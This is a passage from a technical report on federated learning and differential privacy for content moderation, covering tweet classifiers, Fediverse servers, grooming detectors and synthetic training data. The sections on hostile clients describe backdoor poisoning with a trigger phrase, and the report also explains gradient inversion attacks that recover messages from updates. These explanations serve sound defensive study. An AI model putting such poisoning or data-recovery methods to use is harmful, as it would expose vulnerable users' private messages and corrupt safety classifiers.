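| ε = 1.5 | 23 | 5.0% | about 20% lower than without noise |

Central training on 50,000 tweets gave an AUC of 0.93, so the private model was 13 points behind at ε = 5 and 18 points behind at ε = 3. At stricter privacy settings, training became unstable, and four out of ten runs ended with an AUC between 0.1 and 0.3. The next-word predictor had a similar ε of 4.6, but its noise was only 0.02% of the clipping limit because each round averaged about 5,000 users. A large platform could probably get much better results than 628 clients did, though nobody has shown this for the tweet classifier.

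The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the ε values suggest, because all these runs used δ = 0.001. If each client had a 0.001 chance of having all its tweets published, there would be a 47% chance of exposing at least one of the 628 clients. With the next-word predictor's δ, the same calculation for all 763,430 users gives less than 0.1%. A formula that McMahan, Ramage and their co-authors used for much larger populations would give a similar δ for 628 clients, about 0.0008, but it offers little protection to such a small group. Leonidou and colleagues did not test privacy in practice, leaving actual membership inference attacks for future work.

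The burden on users' machines looks manageable. Local training on 100 tweets took about 14 seconds on a laptop and used roughly 2.5 GB of memory. The experiment did not test phones or measure the overhead of sending updates.

### Small social networks that train together

Clients can also be whole organisations. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, and Mastodon is its largest platform. Volunteers run many of the servers and set their own rules, and few have the time or data to build a good classifier alone. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) presents FedMod, a system in which servers train classifiers together without a central coordinator.

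Each server first trains a 172-million-parameter multilingual language model on a few posts that its administrator has labelled. It then looks for other servers whose users discuss similar subjects by comparing lists of trending hashtags. The similarity score is the number of hashtags on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two servers each have ten trending hashtags and share four, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The server requests model parameters from the two most similar servers, averages them with its own and continues training. By default, it repeats the process every 24 hours.

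Zia and colleagues simulated this with 219,577 public posts from 50 Mastodon servers, using 128 labelled posts per server for each of three tasks. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight even though harmful posts are rarer. The first column of figures gives estimated scores for a model that never flags anything.

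| Task | Flag nothing | Server alone | Two random peers | Two similar peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Posts by bots | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

For harmful content, most of the gain came from having any peers at all. Collaboration helped most when labels were scarce. Going from two peers to ten raised macro-F1 by 20% when each server had labelled 16 posts, but by 4% when it had labelled 128. The content warning model still performed poorly, even with similar peers. The study compared FedMod only with servers working alone, so it does not show how much accuracy the servers lose by not pooling their posts.

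A more basic problem with the harmful-content result is that no administrator labelled the posts. Zia and colleagues used Perspective API, a free service from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, threats and other kinds of abuse. They counted a post as harmful if any of six scores exceeded 0.5. FedMod's 0.71 therefore measures how well its classifiers reproduced Perspective's labels. Because the same tool labelled every server's posts, the labels were also far more consistent across servers than those of real administrators would be.

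The researchers recognised this and tried to make the labels less uniform. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, FedMod scored about 0.63, the same as isolated servers with clean labels. When half the servers counted only posts scoring above 0.8 as harmful, the other servers' results fell by less than 3%, which could have been chance. These changes imitate careless or lenient administrators, not two communities that disagree about whether a particular word is a slur or a joke. The content warnings come closer to real disagreement because people applied them to their own posts. Scores were lower for content warnings than for harmful content, and the gain from similar peers was smaller.

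Researchers who use Perspective in place of human labels will soon need another substitute, because it will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective was also poorly suited to labelling private messages, because sending them to an outside service would defeat the purpose of keeping them on the server.

FedMod's privacy benefits are also limited. A server's peers do not receive its labelled posts, but they receive its full model parameters after training on as few as 16 posts, and could use them to test whether a particular post was in the training data. The software Zia and colleagues used supports differential privacy, but they report no results with noise. With three servers and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the average would be 33% of the clipping limit, and the tweet classifier already performed poorly at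 5%.

### Classifying whole conversations

A reply such as "you know what happens next" may be harmless or threatening depending on what came before it. In *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026), servers train a shared model to classify whole conversations. Each server builds a graph whose points are conversations, linking two if the same people took part in both. After removing links that could easily be coincidental, it trains a neural network that combines information about each conversation and the conversations linked to it. A coordinating server averages the model updates from all the servers.

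The network's inputs are figures such as the number of participants, the shape of the reply tree and how negative the tone became, so it has little wording to memorise. Patterns of who talks to whom can also be sensitive, however. The researchers state that sharing updates alone provides no formal privacy guarantee.

On conversations from Pleroma, another Fediverse platform, the system reached a macro-F1 of about 0.70 with 200 labelled conversations per server and 0.66 with 20. Choosing 10 servers per round worked as well as choosing 50. The best macro-F1 on Mastodon was about 0.75, but with only five servers.

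These labels were also generated automatically. A tool called Detoxify scored each post, and a rule turned the scores into a label for the conversation. With the default settings, one toxic reply was enough for a conversation with up to 100 replies to be labelled "toxic". The researchers also tried labels from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and DeTox-Fed scored 0.70 on Pleroma and 0.78 on Mastodon with those. As a check, three of the researchers labelled 500 conversations by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them more often than the Claude and Gemini models they tried did.

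An administrator could use a language model instead of federated training. Given 20 labelled examples from a server, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74 on Pleroma and 0.80 on Mastodon against the Detoxify labels. These scores are higher than DeTox-Fed's in its main tests, though the test conversations differed. However, the server would have to send its conversations to OpenAI. Dolphin 3, a smaller model that a server can run itself, scored only 0.65 on Pleroma and 0.61 on Mastodon. Leonidou and colleagues put the cost of hosted language models at $1.09 to $8.82 per 1,000 conversations, compared with $0.13 for training and running DeTox-Fed. On these figures, federated training looks like the better choice for a community that wants to keep its conversations on its own server.

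### Languages with few labelled examples

Some communities have hardly any labelled data, and commercial tools may not support their language. For *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (2024), Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues recruited people who knew both the language and the local forms of hate speech to collect examples. They simulated four clients, each with sentences about one group: Black people and LGBTQ people in Afrikaans, and LGBTQ people and Ukrainian war victims in Russian. The clients trained together for five rounds, using no more than 15 sentences each.

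The study's summary overstates how consistent the results are. With nine sentences per client, federated training raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.06 for all four groups with both language models. With 15 sentences, the larger model improved by 0.15 for the Afrikaans sentences about Black people and by 0.02 to 0.04 for the other groups, but the smaller model got worse for three of the four groups, by as much as 0.11. With three sentences, federated training hurt more than it helped. The averages come from only five runs, and a different handful of sentences could easily change them.

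Perspective scored 0.75 and 0.81 on the Russian sentences, better than the federated models. On Afrikaans, which Perspective does not support, the larger federated model with 15 sentences per client scored 0.17 and 0.09 higher. Perspective did not consistently flag "moffie", an Afrikaans slur for gay men, or "khokhol", a Russian slur for Ukrainians. A model trained on a few examples from people who know such words can therefore outperform a large general tool, at least in languages the tool does not support.

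Ye and colleagues also let clients keep the last layers of the model private and share only the rest, which reduced what each client had to reveal. With the best number of private layers, this neither improved nor noticeably harmed the results on average. The test sentences were probably easier than real cases, because the researchers kept only those on which two native-level speakers agreed.

### Who labels messages that nobody else can read

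Federated learning suits next-word prediction on keyboards because the word a person types next is the correct label. According to McMahan, Moore and their co-authors, one property of an ideal problem for federated learning is that labels come naturally from users' behaviour. Moderation rarely has this property. For example, a user may block someone for threatening her friend or for being boring, and the block alone does not show which.

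With Leonidou and Kourtellis's proposed add-on, users would correct automatic labels. This could protect Ana, since marking Ben's message on her own phone would help train the shared classifier without sending Meta a report. But if 8% of posts are harmful, she would have to review about 625 posts to find 50 harmful examples, the number each simulated client had. People also disagree about what is harmful, and no trained reviewer would be checking the labels on users' phones to notice when two people had labelled the same insult differently.

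Server administrators are a more realistic source of labels. FedMod needs 128 labels from each administrator, in batches of 16, and administrators already have access to their server's public posts and authority over its rules. Labeling private messages, however, would require administrators to read them.

An existing classifier can label messages on the device without any effort from users, but the new model will learn the old one's errors. If the classifier misses the slur "moffie", it will mark messages containing the word as harmless on every phone, and averaging thousands of updates will reinforce the error. Automatic labels are more useful as suggestions that people correct, especially if the device shows them only the messages that the classifier labelled with low confidence.

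### Hostile and careless clients

A service cannot check training data that it cannot read. Suppose Ben joins the three clients in the earlier example. He sends an update of −5.00 for "rat" and falsely claims to have 500 labelled messages, as many as the others combined. Under plain federated averaging, the parameter falls from 0.40 to −2.07, and the classifier treats the insult as a sign that a message is harmless.

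Clipping, which DP-FedAvg uses for privacy, also limits this attack. With C = 0.30 and equal weights, Ben's update is clipped to −0.30, and the parameter ends at about 0.43 before noise. Without him, it would have reached 0.53, so one client in four still has a large effect. Among 1,000 clients, he could shift the average by only 0.0003 per round, but someone with 100 fake accounts could shift it by 0.03 in each round that included them all.

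A careful attacker would send a less conspicuous update than −5.00. In a backdoor attack, a client trains the model to behave normally except when it encounters a chosen trigger. The people harassing Dana could label every message containing "the lighthouse", their code for her flat, as harmless. The classifier's overall accuracy would barely change, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem. According to *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), defences that look for statistically unusual updates are less effective against such attacks, because the attacker's update resembles an honest one.

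FedMod's test of opposing policies indicates how much damage crude sabotage could do. When a quarter of the servers reversed all their labels, macro-F1 on the others fell by 8%, though they still did better than they would have alone. When half the servers did so, collaborating became worse than working alone. A real attacker could target a particular server. FedMod chooses peers by their trending hashtags, so a hostile server could promote the same hashtags as its target until the target selected it. If the target used two peers, the hostile server would supply about a third of the averaged model. Zia and colleagues suggest reputation systems as a possible defence but have not tested one.

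Clients can also damage a model unintentionally. Zhu and colleagues trained a small chat model across ten simulated clients, with harmful requests and compliant answers making up 40% of the data. An automated attack that keeps rewording harmful requests then succeeded 77% of the time. Their remedy is a small filter on each device that detects harmful examples and replaces the answers with refusals before training. A moderation classifier needs harmful examples, so its filter would instead look for doubtful labels. That filter could make the same mistakes as any other automatic labeller, and a malicious client could switch it off.

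Privacy protections make hostile clients harder to detect. A server that receives each update separately can compare them and reject outliers, but secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates. If the service discovers an attacker months later, deleting the account will not remove the effect of the attacker's updates on the classifier.

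## Detecting grooming in private chats with federated learning and added noise

Grooming is how an adult wins a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Much of it happens in private messages over weeks or months, so a classifier meant to catch it early has to learn from real conversations. Few datasets would do more harm if they leaked. Federated learning keeps the conversations on the phones, but the model updates the phones send can still reveal what the messages say.

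### Recovering messages from an update

In the simplest kind of leak, an update shows which words are on a phone. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that many language models have separate parameters for each word, and that training changes a word's parameters only if the word occurs in the training text. Suppose Nora, a 12-year-old, has a message that says "don't tell your mum about us". The server could see that "tell" and "mum" occur on her phone, but not in what order.

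A gradient inversion attack reconstructs the text itself from a phone's update. Updates are built from gradients, which show how much and in which direction each parameter should change to fit an example better. The attacker also has the model that the phone started from. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the general method, in which the attacker starts with random text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the text until that gradient matches the real one. Early attacks worked well on images because pixels can be changed by tiny amounts. Words can't be adjusted this way, so for years the attacks recovered only short or approximate pieces of text.

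Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, replaced the gradual adjustment with a yes-or-no test. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, with 768 numbers in a small model. For a layer with parameters W, inputs X and outputs Y, the gradient of the training error L is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

In the first attention layer, the rows of X are the embeddings of the tokens in the text, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of those embeddings. If the text has fewer than 768 tokens, these sums cover only part of the embedding space, and the embedding of a token that isn't in the text almost certainly lies outside that part. The attacker can therefore test whether each token in the vocabulary appears in the text, then use the next layer to test the order of the tokens.

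On GPT-2, a small language model, DAGER recovered batches of 16 film reviews almost perfectly. It recovered about 95% of the words even when the client trained on the text for ten passes before sending its update, as in federated averaging. BERT, the model used in the grooming study below, processes the whole text at once, which makes word order harder to recover. DAGER recovered single sentences from BERT perfectly, but only 37% to 74% of the words in batches of eight.

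DAGER needs an individual client's update, but Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that another participant can extract sentences from the combined update. Every client receives the model before and after a round, so it can calculate the combined update and subtract its own contribution. The attack builds candidate sentences from the words whose parameters changed and keeps the sentences whose gradients are consistently present in the update. It then subtracts their gradients and searches what remains. In a test with 128 short sentences from four other clients, the first pass recovered 51 exactly, and repeating the process brought the total to 100, with no false ones.

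Clipping the gradients did nothing to stop this attack, but adding random noise cut exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested. Recovery also fell to about 40% when the update contained 512 sentences. The attack works best on one family of model designs, and the researchers tested it on models that predict the next word rather than on moderation classifiers. Zero exact recovery doesn't rule out partial reconstruction or membership inference.

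### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the sum of many clients' updates without seeing any single one. In Bonawitz and colleagues' design, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

The table shows this for the updates that Ana, Dana and Leo computed for the word "rat" in the earlier example. The updates are in hundredths and unweighted. The numbers wrap round to 0 after 999, as hours do on a clock, so Leo's total of −825 becomes 175.

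| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | +417, +85 | 562 |
| Dana | 20 | −417, +730 | 333 |
| Leo | −10 | −85, −730 | 175 |
| Sum | 70 | 0 | 1,070, which wraps to 70 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 70, but 562 tells it nothing about Ana's 60.

If Leo's phone loses its connection before it sends anything, his masks no longer cancel and the sum is useless. Each client splits its mask secrets into pieces and gives one to every other client, so that a large enough group can help the server remove a missing client's masks. A dishonest server could exploit this by pretending Leo had dropped out and asking for the pieces that unmask the update he did send. To prevent that, each client adds a second, personal mask. The other clients release the pieces for Leo's shared masks or for his personal one, but never both. The protocol needs at least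 two thirds of the clients to finish to protect against a server that lies about dropouts. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

Phones cannot independently check each other's identity, so they exchange keys through the server. A malicious server could impersonate other phones during this exchange, a risk that Bonawitz and colleagues accept as hard to avoid.

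Even when the protocol works perfectly, the server learns from the sum that somebody in the group has a message with the word "mum". In small groups the sum may reveal much more. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a server could still carry out gradient inversion when it saw only combined gradients. The guarantee also covers just one round at a time, according to the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024). If the same 100 phones take part in two successive rounds and Nora's joins them only in the second, the difference between the two sums is a rough copy of her update. Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model unchanged, so it doesn't stop membership inference. Noise can limit both membership inference and what the sum reveals.

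### A grooming detector for phones

Chehbouni and colleagues tested several ways of adding noise to a grooming detector. They simulated 10,000 phones and, in most experiments, trained the detector with federated averaging for 100 rounds, using a random tenth of the phones in each round.

On each phone, BERT converts a segment of up to 150 messages into a list of 768 numbers, x, that summarises it. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

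score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The phones train only the 768 weights and the constant, and leave BERT unchanged. This keeps the training small enough to run on thousands of phones, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Vogt and colleagues (2021) trained all of BERT centrally, and their model scored 0.81 on the study's main measure, compared with 0.64 for the federated detector. No noise setting in the main comparison lowered the score by as much.

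Leaving BERT unchanged blocks DAGER, which needs gradients from BERT's own layers, but the updates can still reveal a lot. For a single segment with summary x, label y (1 for grooming, 0 for harmless) and score p, the gradient for the weights is (p − y)·x and the gradient for the constant is p − y. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. A real update mixes about 30 segments, which makes this much harder. But the update could still show that a child has reported grooming, because only the phones of such children hold more grooming examples than harmless ones.

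The conversations came from PANC, a public dataset. Its grooming examples come from the website Perverted Justice, which published chats between offenders and adults posing as children. Its harmless examples come from internet chat rooms and Omegle, a service that paired strangers. The training set contains 1,753 segments from 298 grooming conversations, and 17,598 harmless segments.

Most children never meet a groomer, so most phones would have only harmless examples, which would push the model towards classifying everything as harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore gave every phone 10 grooming and 10 harmless segments as "warm-up" data. In practice this data would be public or synthetic, but in the experiment it was a tenth of the training set. A phone with a grooming conversation had about eight grooming segments of its own.

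The simulated phones were more alike than real ones would be because they shared many of the same conversations. Each harmless phone held 11 conversations, so filling 10,000 phones took roughly 110,000 conversations, but the federated training set had only about 15,000. The average conversation must have appeared on about seven phones.

### Scoring early warnings

A detector is of little use if it recognises grooming only after the child has met the offender. The system therefore checks a conversation as it develops, using a window of 50 messages that moves forward one message at a time. It raises an alarm when at least five of the last ten windows look like grooming, and it never marks an ongoing conversation as safe.

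The study's early-warning score, which the researchers call F-latency, is the F1 score multiplied by a "speed" between 0 and 1. An alarm after l messages has the penalty

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

An alarm on the first message has no penalty, and p is set so that the penalty reaches 50% at the median number of messages per user. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty across the grooming conversations in which the system raised an alarm. A speed of 0.79 means the median alarm came after about 39% of the median number of messages per user.

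| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Speed | Early-warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up data only | 98% | 33% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Central training | 95% | 62% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Federated | 85% | 79% | 3% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Central, stricter threshold | 83% | 88% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Federated, stricter threshold | 78% | 89% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The model trained only on warm-up data flagged almost a quarter of harmless conversations, so training on the phones' own chats improved the detector. Federated training did about as well as central training overall. When both models had a false positive rate of 1%, the central model caught more groomers but caught them later. The gap in recall is only about ten of the roughly 200 grooming conversations in the test set, so it could be due to chance.

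### Three places to add noise

None of the models above has a formal privacy guarantee. Chehbouni and colleagues added noise at three points and compared the results at the ordinary threshold.

| Where the noise goes | Privacy setting | What the guarantee covers | Does the server get data without noise? | False positive rate | Early-warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | Nothing | Yes, each update | 3% | 0.64 |
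| Text summary (metric DP) | η = 20 | One segment, compared with similar ones | No | 2% | 0.52 |
| Local training (DP-SGD) | ε = 1 per round | One segment | No | 4% | 0.61 |
| Combined updates (DP-FedAvg) | ε = 1 in total | Everything on one phone | Yes, each update | 3% | 0.63 |

**Noise on the text summary.** With metric DP, the phone adds noise to the 768 numbers before any training, so even the training code never uses the true summary. Ordinary differential privacy would require any two texts to become almost indistinguishable, which would destroy their meaning. Metric DP relaxes this in proportion to the distance d between two summaries x and x′:

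Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(η·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

With η = 20, the probabilities of two summaries 0.05 apart can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. At a distance of 1, the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to offer any protection. An attacker may therefore be unable to tell which of two similar sexual messages Nora received but still know that she received one.

To choose η, the researchers tried to match each noisy summary to the nearest original in the training set. This attack identified 99% of the originals at η = 55, 34% at η = 20 and none at η = 5. Lower values of η add more noise, and at η = 10 the detector was already useless, with an early-warning score of 0.06. Even at η = 20, it took up to 1,531 messages to raise an alarm, compared with about 600 for the other private models. Averaging across phones probably helps less with this method, because each phone learns from distorted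 text.

**Noise in local training.** DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, lets the phone use the true summaries but limits what it learns from any one of them. The phone repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of segments.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each segment.
3. Shrink any gradient whose size exceeds a limit C.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise with standard deviation z · C, and divide by the batch size.
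5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

For example, a batch of four segments might produce gradients of 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 5.0 for one parameter. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the last gradient to 1.0 and the sum from 5.8 to 1.8. If z = 1 and the noise is −0.5, the sum becomes 1.3 and the average 0.33, whereas ordinary training would have used 1.45. Clipping keeps the unusual segment from dominating the result, and the noise helps hide whether it was in the batch. The accounting of ε works as it does for DP-FedAvg, with training steps in place of rounds.

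Updates already contain noise when they reach the server, so the privacy guarantee holds against the server too. Each phone has only about 30 segments, so its update is very noisy, but averaging around 1,000 updates cancels much of the noise. The early-warning score was 0.61 with ε = 1 and 0.57 with ε = 0.5.

DP-FedAvg, the method used in the tweet experiment, adds noise to the combined updates. It gave the best result of the private methods, 0.63, and is the only one whose guarantee covers all of a phone's data throughout training. It protects Nora from other participants and from anyone who later uses the model, but not from the server.

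Secure aggregation could close that gap, but only if the server could not remove the noise. *Lotto* (2024) describes how each client can add an equal share of the noise before masking its update. For the total noise from 1,000 phones to have a standard deviation of 0.30, each phone would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.30/√1,000, or about 0.009. One phone's share would hide almost nothing, but the server would see only the sum. If some phones drop out, their noise is missing from the sum, so the others need to add slightly more. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest secure aggregation as future work and did not test combining it with noise added on the phones.

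With about 200 grooming conversations, the differences between 0.61, 0.63 and 0.64 are too small to rank these methods with confidence, though the drop to 0.52 is more convincing. The privacy settings are also not equivalent, because η = 20 and the two values of ε = 1 measure different things.

### Why one segment is too little to protect

The study's DP-SGD guarantee limits what anyone can learn about a single segment of up to 150 messages. Grooming is a long process, so many segments would reveal the most sensitive fact about Nora, that a man has been grooming her. Hiding any one of them does little to hide that fact. If she has eight such segments, their epsilons can add up to 8 in a single round.

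The researchers also calculated ε separately for each phone and each round, so the reported value is not the total for training. With a tenth of the phones training in each of 100 rounds, the average phone takes part ten times, and about 7% take part 15 times or more. Simply adding up ten rounds gives ε = 10 for one segment, which raises the factor from 2.7 to about 22,000. For all eight of Nora's segments, it gives ε = 80, which guarantees practically no privacy. More careful accounting might give lower totals, but the study did not calculate any.

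Chehbouni and colleagues argue that real services have so many users that a phone would rarely take part twice. This is plausible for a large messaging app. If 1,000 of 10 million phones trained in each of 100 rounds, at most 1% of the phones would take part. But the guarantee would still cover only one segment. Noise on the combined updates is therefore better suited to a child's chat history, provided that something also protects the individual updates from the server.

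### About 10,000 false alarms

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but grooming is rare. Suppose a service checks a million conversations, 100 of which involve grooming. With the federated model's recall of 78% and false positive rate of 1%, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 78 | 22 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The study's reported precision at this threshold is higher, at 89%, because grooming made up 11% of its test segments, compared with 0.01% of conversations in this example. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

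These figures are for the model without noise, because the study gives no results at a 1% false positive rate for the private versions. At its ordinary threshold, the DP-FedAvg model would catch 86 of the 100 groomers and flag about 30,000 harmless conversations. The 1% rate is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same test set they used to measure the results.

The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. In Chehbouni and colleagues' design, the phone warns only the child, who decides whether to continue the conversation or report it. A false warning to a child is much less serious than sending 10,000 innocent people's chats to the police, but frequent false alarms would teach children to ignore the warnings. A child with 50 harmless conversations would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

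The researchers expect the system to make more mistakes on intimate or sexual conversations between adults, and they name sex workers, LGBTQ people and people who date online as groups at risk. They say law enforcement should never use such a system directly.

### Staged chats and unreported abuse

The recall and false-alarm figures may not hold for chats with real children. The volunteers in the Perverted Justice chats wanted offenders to be explicit and to arrange a meeting, which a real child usually would not want. Earlier research found that these chats lack some features of real grooming, including overt persuasion and sexual extortion. The harmless examples are also unrepresentative because they are conversations between strangers rather than friends and relatives. The grooming and harmless chats come from different websites, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the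 website.

The proposed design includes a reporting button, and real reports could eventually supply better examples. But a groomed child often trusts the abuser and doesn't realise anything is wrong. If Nora never reports the conversation, her phone might label it harmless and train the shared model to miss similar ones. The researchers suggest first training a model on chats from convicted offenders and then asking users to confirm its warnings, but this confirmation still depends on the child's judgment. Alerting a parent or social worker would probably reveal more cases, but it would reduce the child's privacy. Conviction data is also biased, because some ethnic groups are over-represented in prisons and the model could come to associate their way of writing with grooming.

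A guarantee for one phone doesn't fully protect Nora, because other people's phones may also hold information about her. Maya was left unprotected for the same reason. The original conversation is on both Nora's phone and the man's. If both phones take part in training with ε = 1 per phone, the worst-case guarantee for that conversation is ε = 2. Chehbouni and colleagues warn services not to promise users that protecting their data will protect their privacy in the ordinary sense.

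### EU rules on scanning private messages

In the EU, services that voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse rely on a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The previous exemption expired in April 2026, and the European Parliament fast-tracked its revival in July, as Lekander (2026) reported in *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules*. The new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). It therefore does not permit services to run grooming detectors on those messages.

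Talks on a permanent law ended without a deal in December 2026, according to Lekander's *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*, so the temporary rules remain in force. At least nine member states want the permanent law to allow voluntary scanning for grooming as well as for known and new abuse images. The Parliament wants searches to target specific users, with prior approval, and to look only for known images. The temporary rules concern scanning, and a service that wants to train a classifier on private messages must also comply with the GDPR.

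## Google's safety classifier trained on synthetic data

The grooming detector was trained on real chats, with noise limiting how much it could retain. Google instead trained a classifier on synthetic examples. The classifier checks the output of a language model designed for mobile devices for inappropriate content, as Kurakin and Ponomareva explained in May 2024. Real examples of unsafe content are highly sensitive, and Google did not want the classifier's judgments to reveal anything about the users who supplied those examples.

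This protection matters more for a classifier that runs on a phone than for one on a company's server. The phone's owner can query the classifier without limit and may be able to read its exact scores, as the attacker in Hughes and colleagues' study could.

### Turning real abuse into artificial abuse

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Take a language model trained on public text.
2. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on real unsafe content.
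3. Have it generate artificial unsafe content.
4. Train the classifier on the artificial content in the ordinary way.

*Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in detail. In step 2, each example starts with its label, so a training text might read "[threat] Tell her I'm coming round tonight." In step 3, the prompt "[threat]" produces a new message, such as "I know when you finish work."

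Without the noise in step 2, the new message could be a near-copy of a real one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field, calls it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature.

Only step 2 needs noise because differential privacy survives any further processing. Let M be the private fine-tuning and f everything that happens afterwards, including generating the text and training the classifier. For any set T of possible classifiers, let f⁻¹(T) be the set of language models that lead to a classifier in T. Then

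Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

The classifier therefore has the same ε and δ as the language model. (If f makes random choices, the same argument holds for each possible outcome.) Staff can read the artificial messages, filter them and keep them for years without weakening the guarantee. Google used this freedom to filter, augment and mix its training data.

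The privacy guarantee does not cover any later step that uses the real data, such as adding real reports to the synthetic ones or using real reports to choose the classifier's threshold.

It also fails if the model in step 1 has already seen the sensitive text. Earlier studies had used GPT-2 to generate "private" versions of IMDB film reviews. Kurakin and colleagues found 136 of those reviews in part of a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. For their own experiments, they removed from the public training text every passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the test datasets. A moderation team would have the same problem with public posts, which web crawlers may have collected before anyone reported them.

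### Why training fewer parameters helps

DP-SGD limits the size of each example's whole gradient to C and adds separate noise to every parameter it trains. With d trained parameters and a noise multiplier z, the total size of the noise is about z · C · √d. Training more parameters therefore adds noise without raising the limit on what each example can contribute.

Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column follows from the formula.

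| Method | Parameters trained | Total noise, relative to prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 442 |
| LoRA | about 20 million | 22 |
| Prompt tuning | about 41 thousand | 1 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each of the model's large parameter tables, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, L and R, so that the layer uses W + LR. A 4,096 by 32,768 table has 134 million entries. If L has eight columns and R has eight rows, together they have only about 295,000. Prompt tuning leaves the whole model unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers that goes before the text and takes up about as much room as ten tokens.

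The researchers treated three public datasets as if they were sensitive, generated synthetic versions and trained classifiers on them. These are the accuracies of BERT classifiers on real test data, with ε = 1 wherever training was private:

| Training data | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | AG News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | 93.7% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Real, private training | 88.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
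| Synthetic, full fine-tuning | 79.1% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Synthetic, prompt tuning | 88.1% | 94.1% | 83.9% |
| Synthetic, LoRA | 90.0% | 95.5% | 89.4% |

LoRA did best. Prompt tuning needs less noise, but its 41 thousand parameters are probably too few to learn the style of a dataset. Without noise, full fine-tuning slightly outperformed LoRA on the film reviews, by 93.2% to 91.6%.

With LoRA, classifiers trained on synthetic text did better than those trained privately on the real text for both review datasets, and slightly worse for the news. A simpler classifier with no public pre-training gained much more from synthetic text, rising from 69.3% to 87.6% on film reviews. Synthetic text can't contain more information about the real reviews than the reviews themselves, so the gain probably came from the public text used to train the 8-billion-parameter generator. The comparison therefore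 partly measures how much public text each method could draw on. A moderation team would still benefit, provided that public text resembles the abuse it needs to detect.

Starting prompt tuning from small random numbers instead of the embeddings of real words raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 72% to 88%. The researchers also chose not to train the model to predict the label at the start of each example, so that noise would not corrupt its response to the labels. Generating six times as much text as the original dataset, rather than the same amount, raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

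### What Google's account leaves out

Kurakin and Ponomareva report that Google used the method, but they give no ε, δ or accuracy for the production classifier. They also don't say how many real examples Google used or whether the privacy guarantee covers a message or a person.

The public experiments cannot fill this gap because their datasets have almost equal numbers of examples in each class, whereas unsafe content is rare and varied. Their privacy guarantee also covers only one text of up to 512 tokens and excludes the extra training runs used to choose settings. Its δ is one divided by the number of training examples, but it should be much smaller.

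The reported ε values are probably too low as well. Kurakin and colleagues calculated them as if each training batch were an independent random sample, but they shuffled the data and worked through it in order. According to the 2025 guide, this common shortcut can understate ε by a factor of up to four, so a reported ε of 1 might really be 4.

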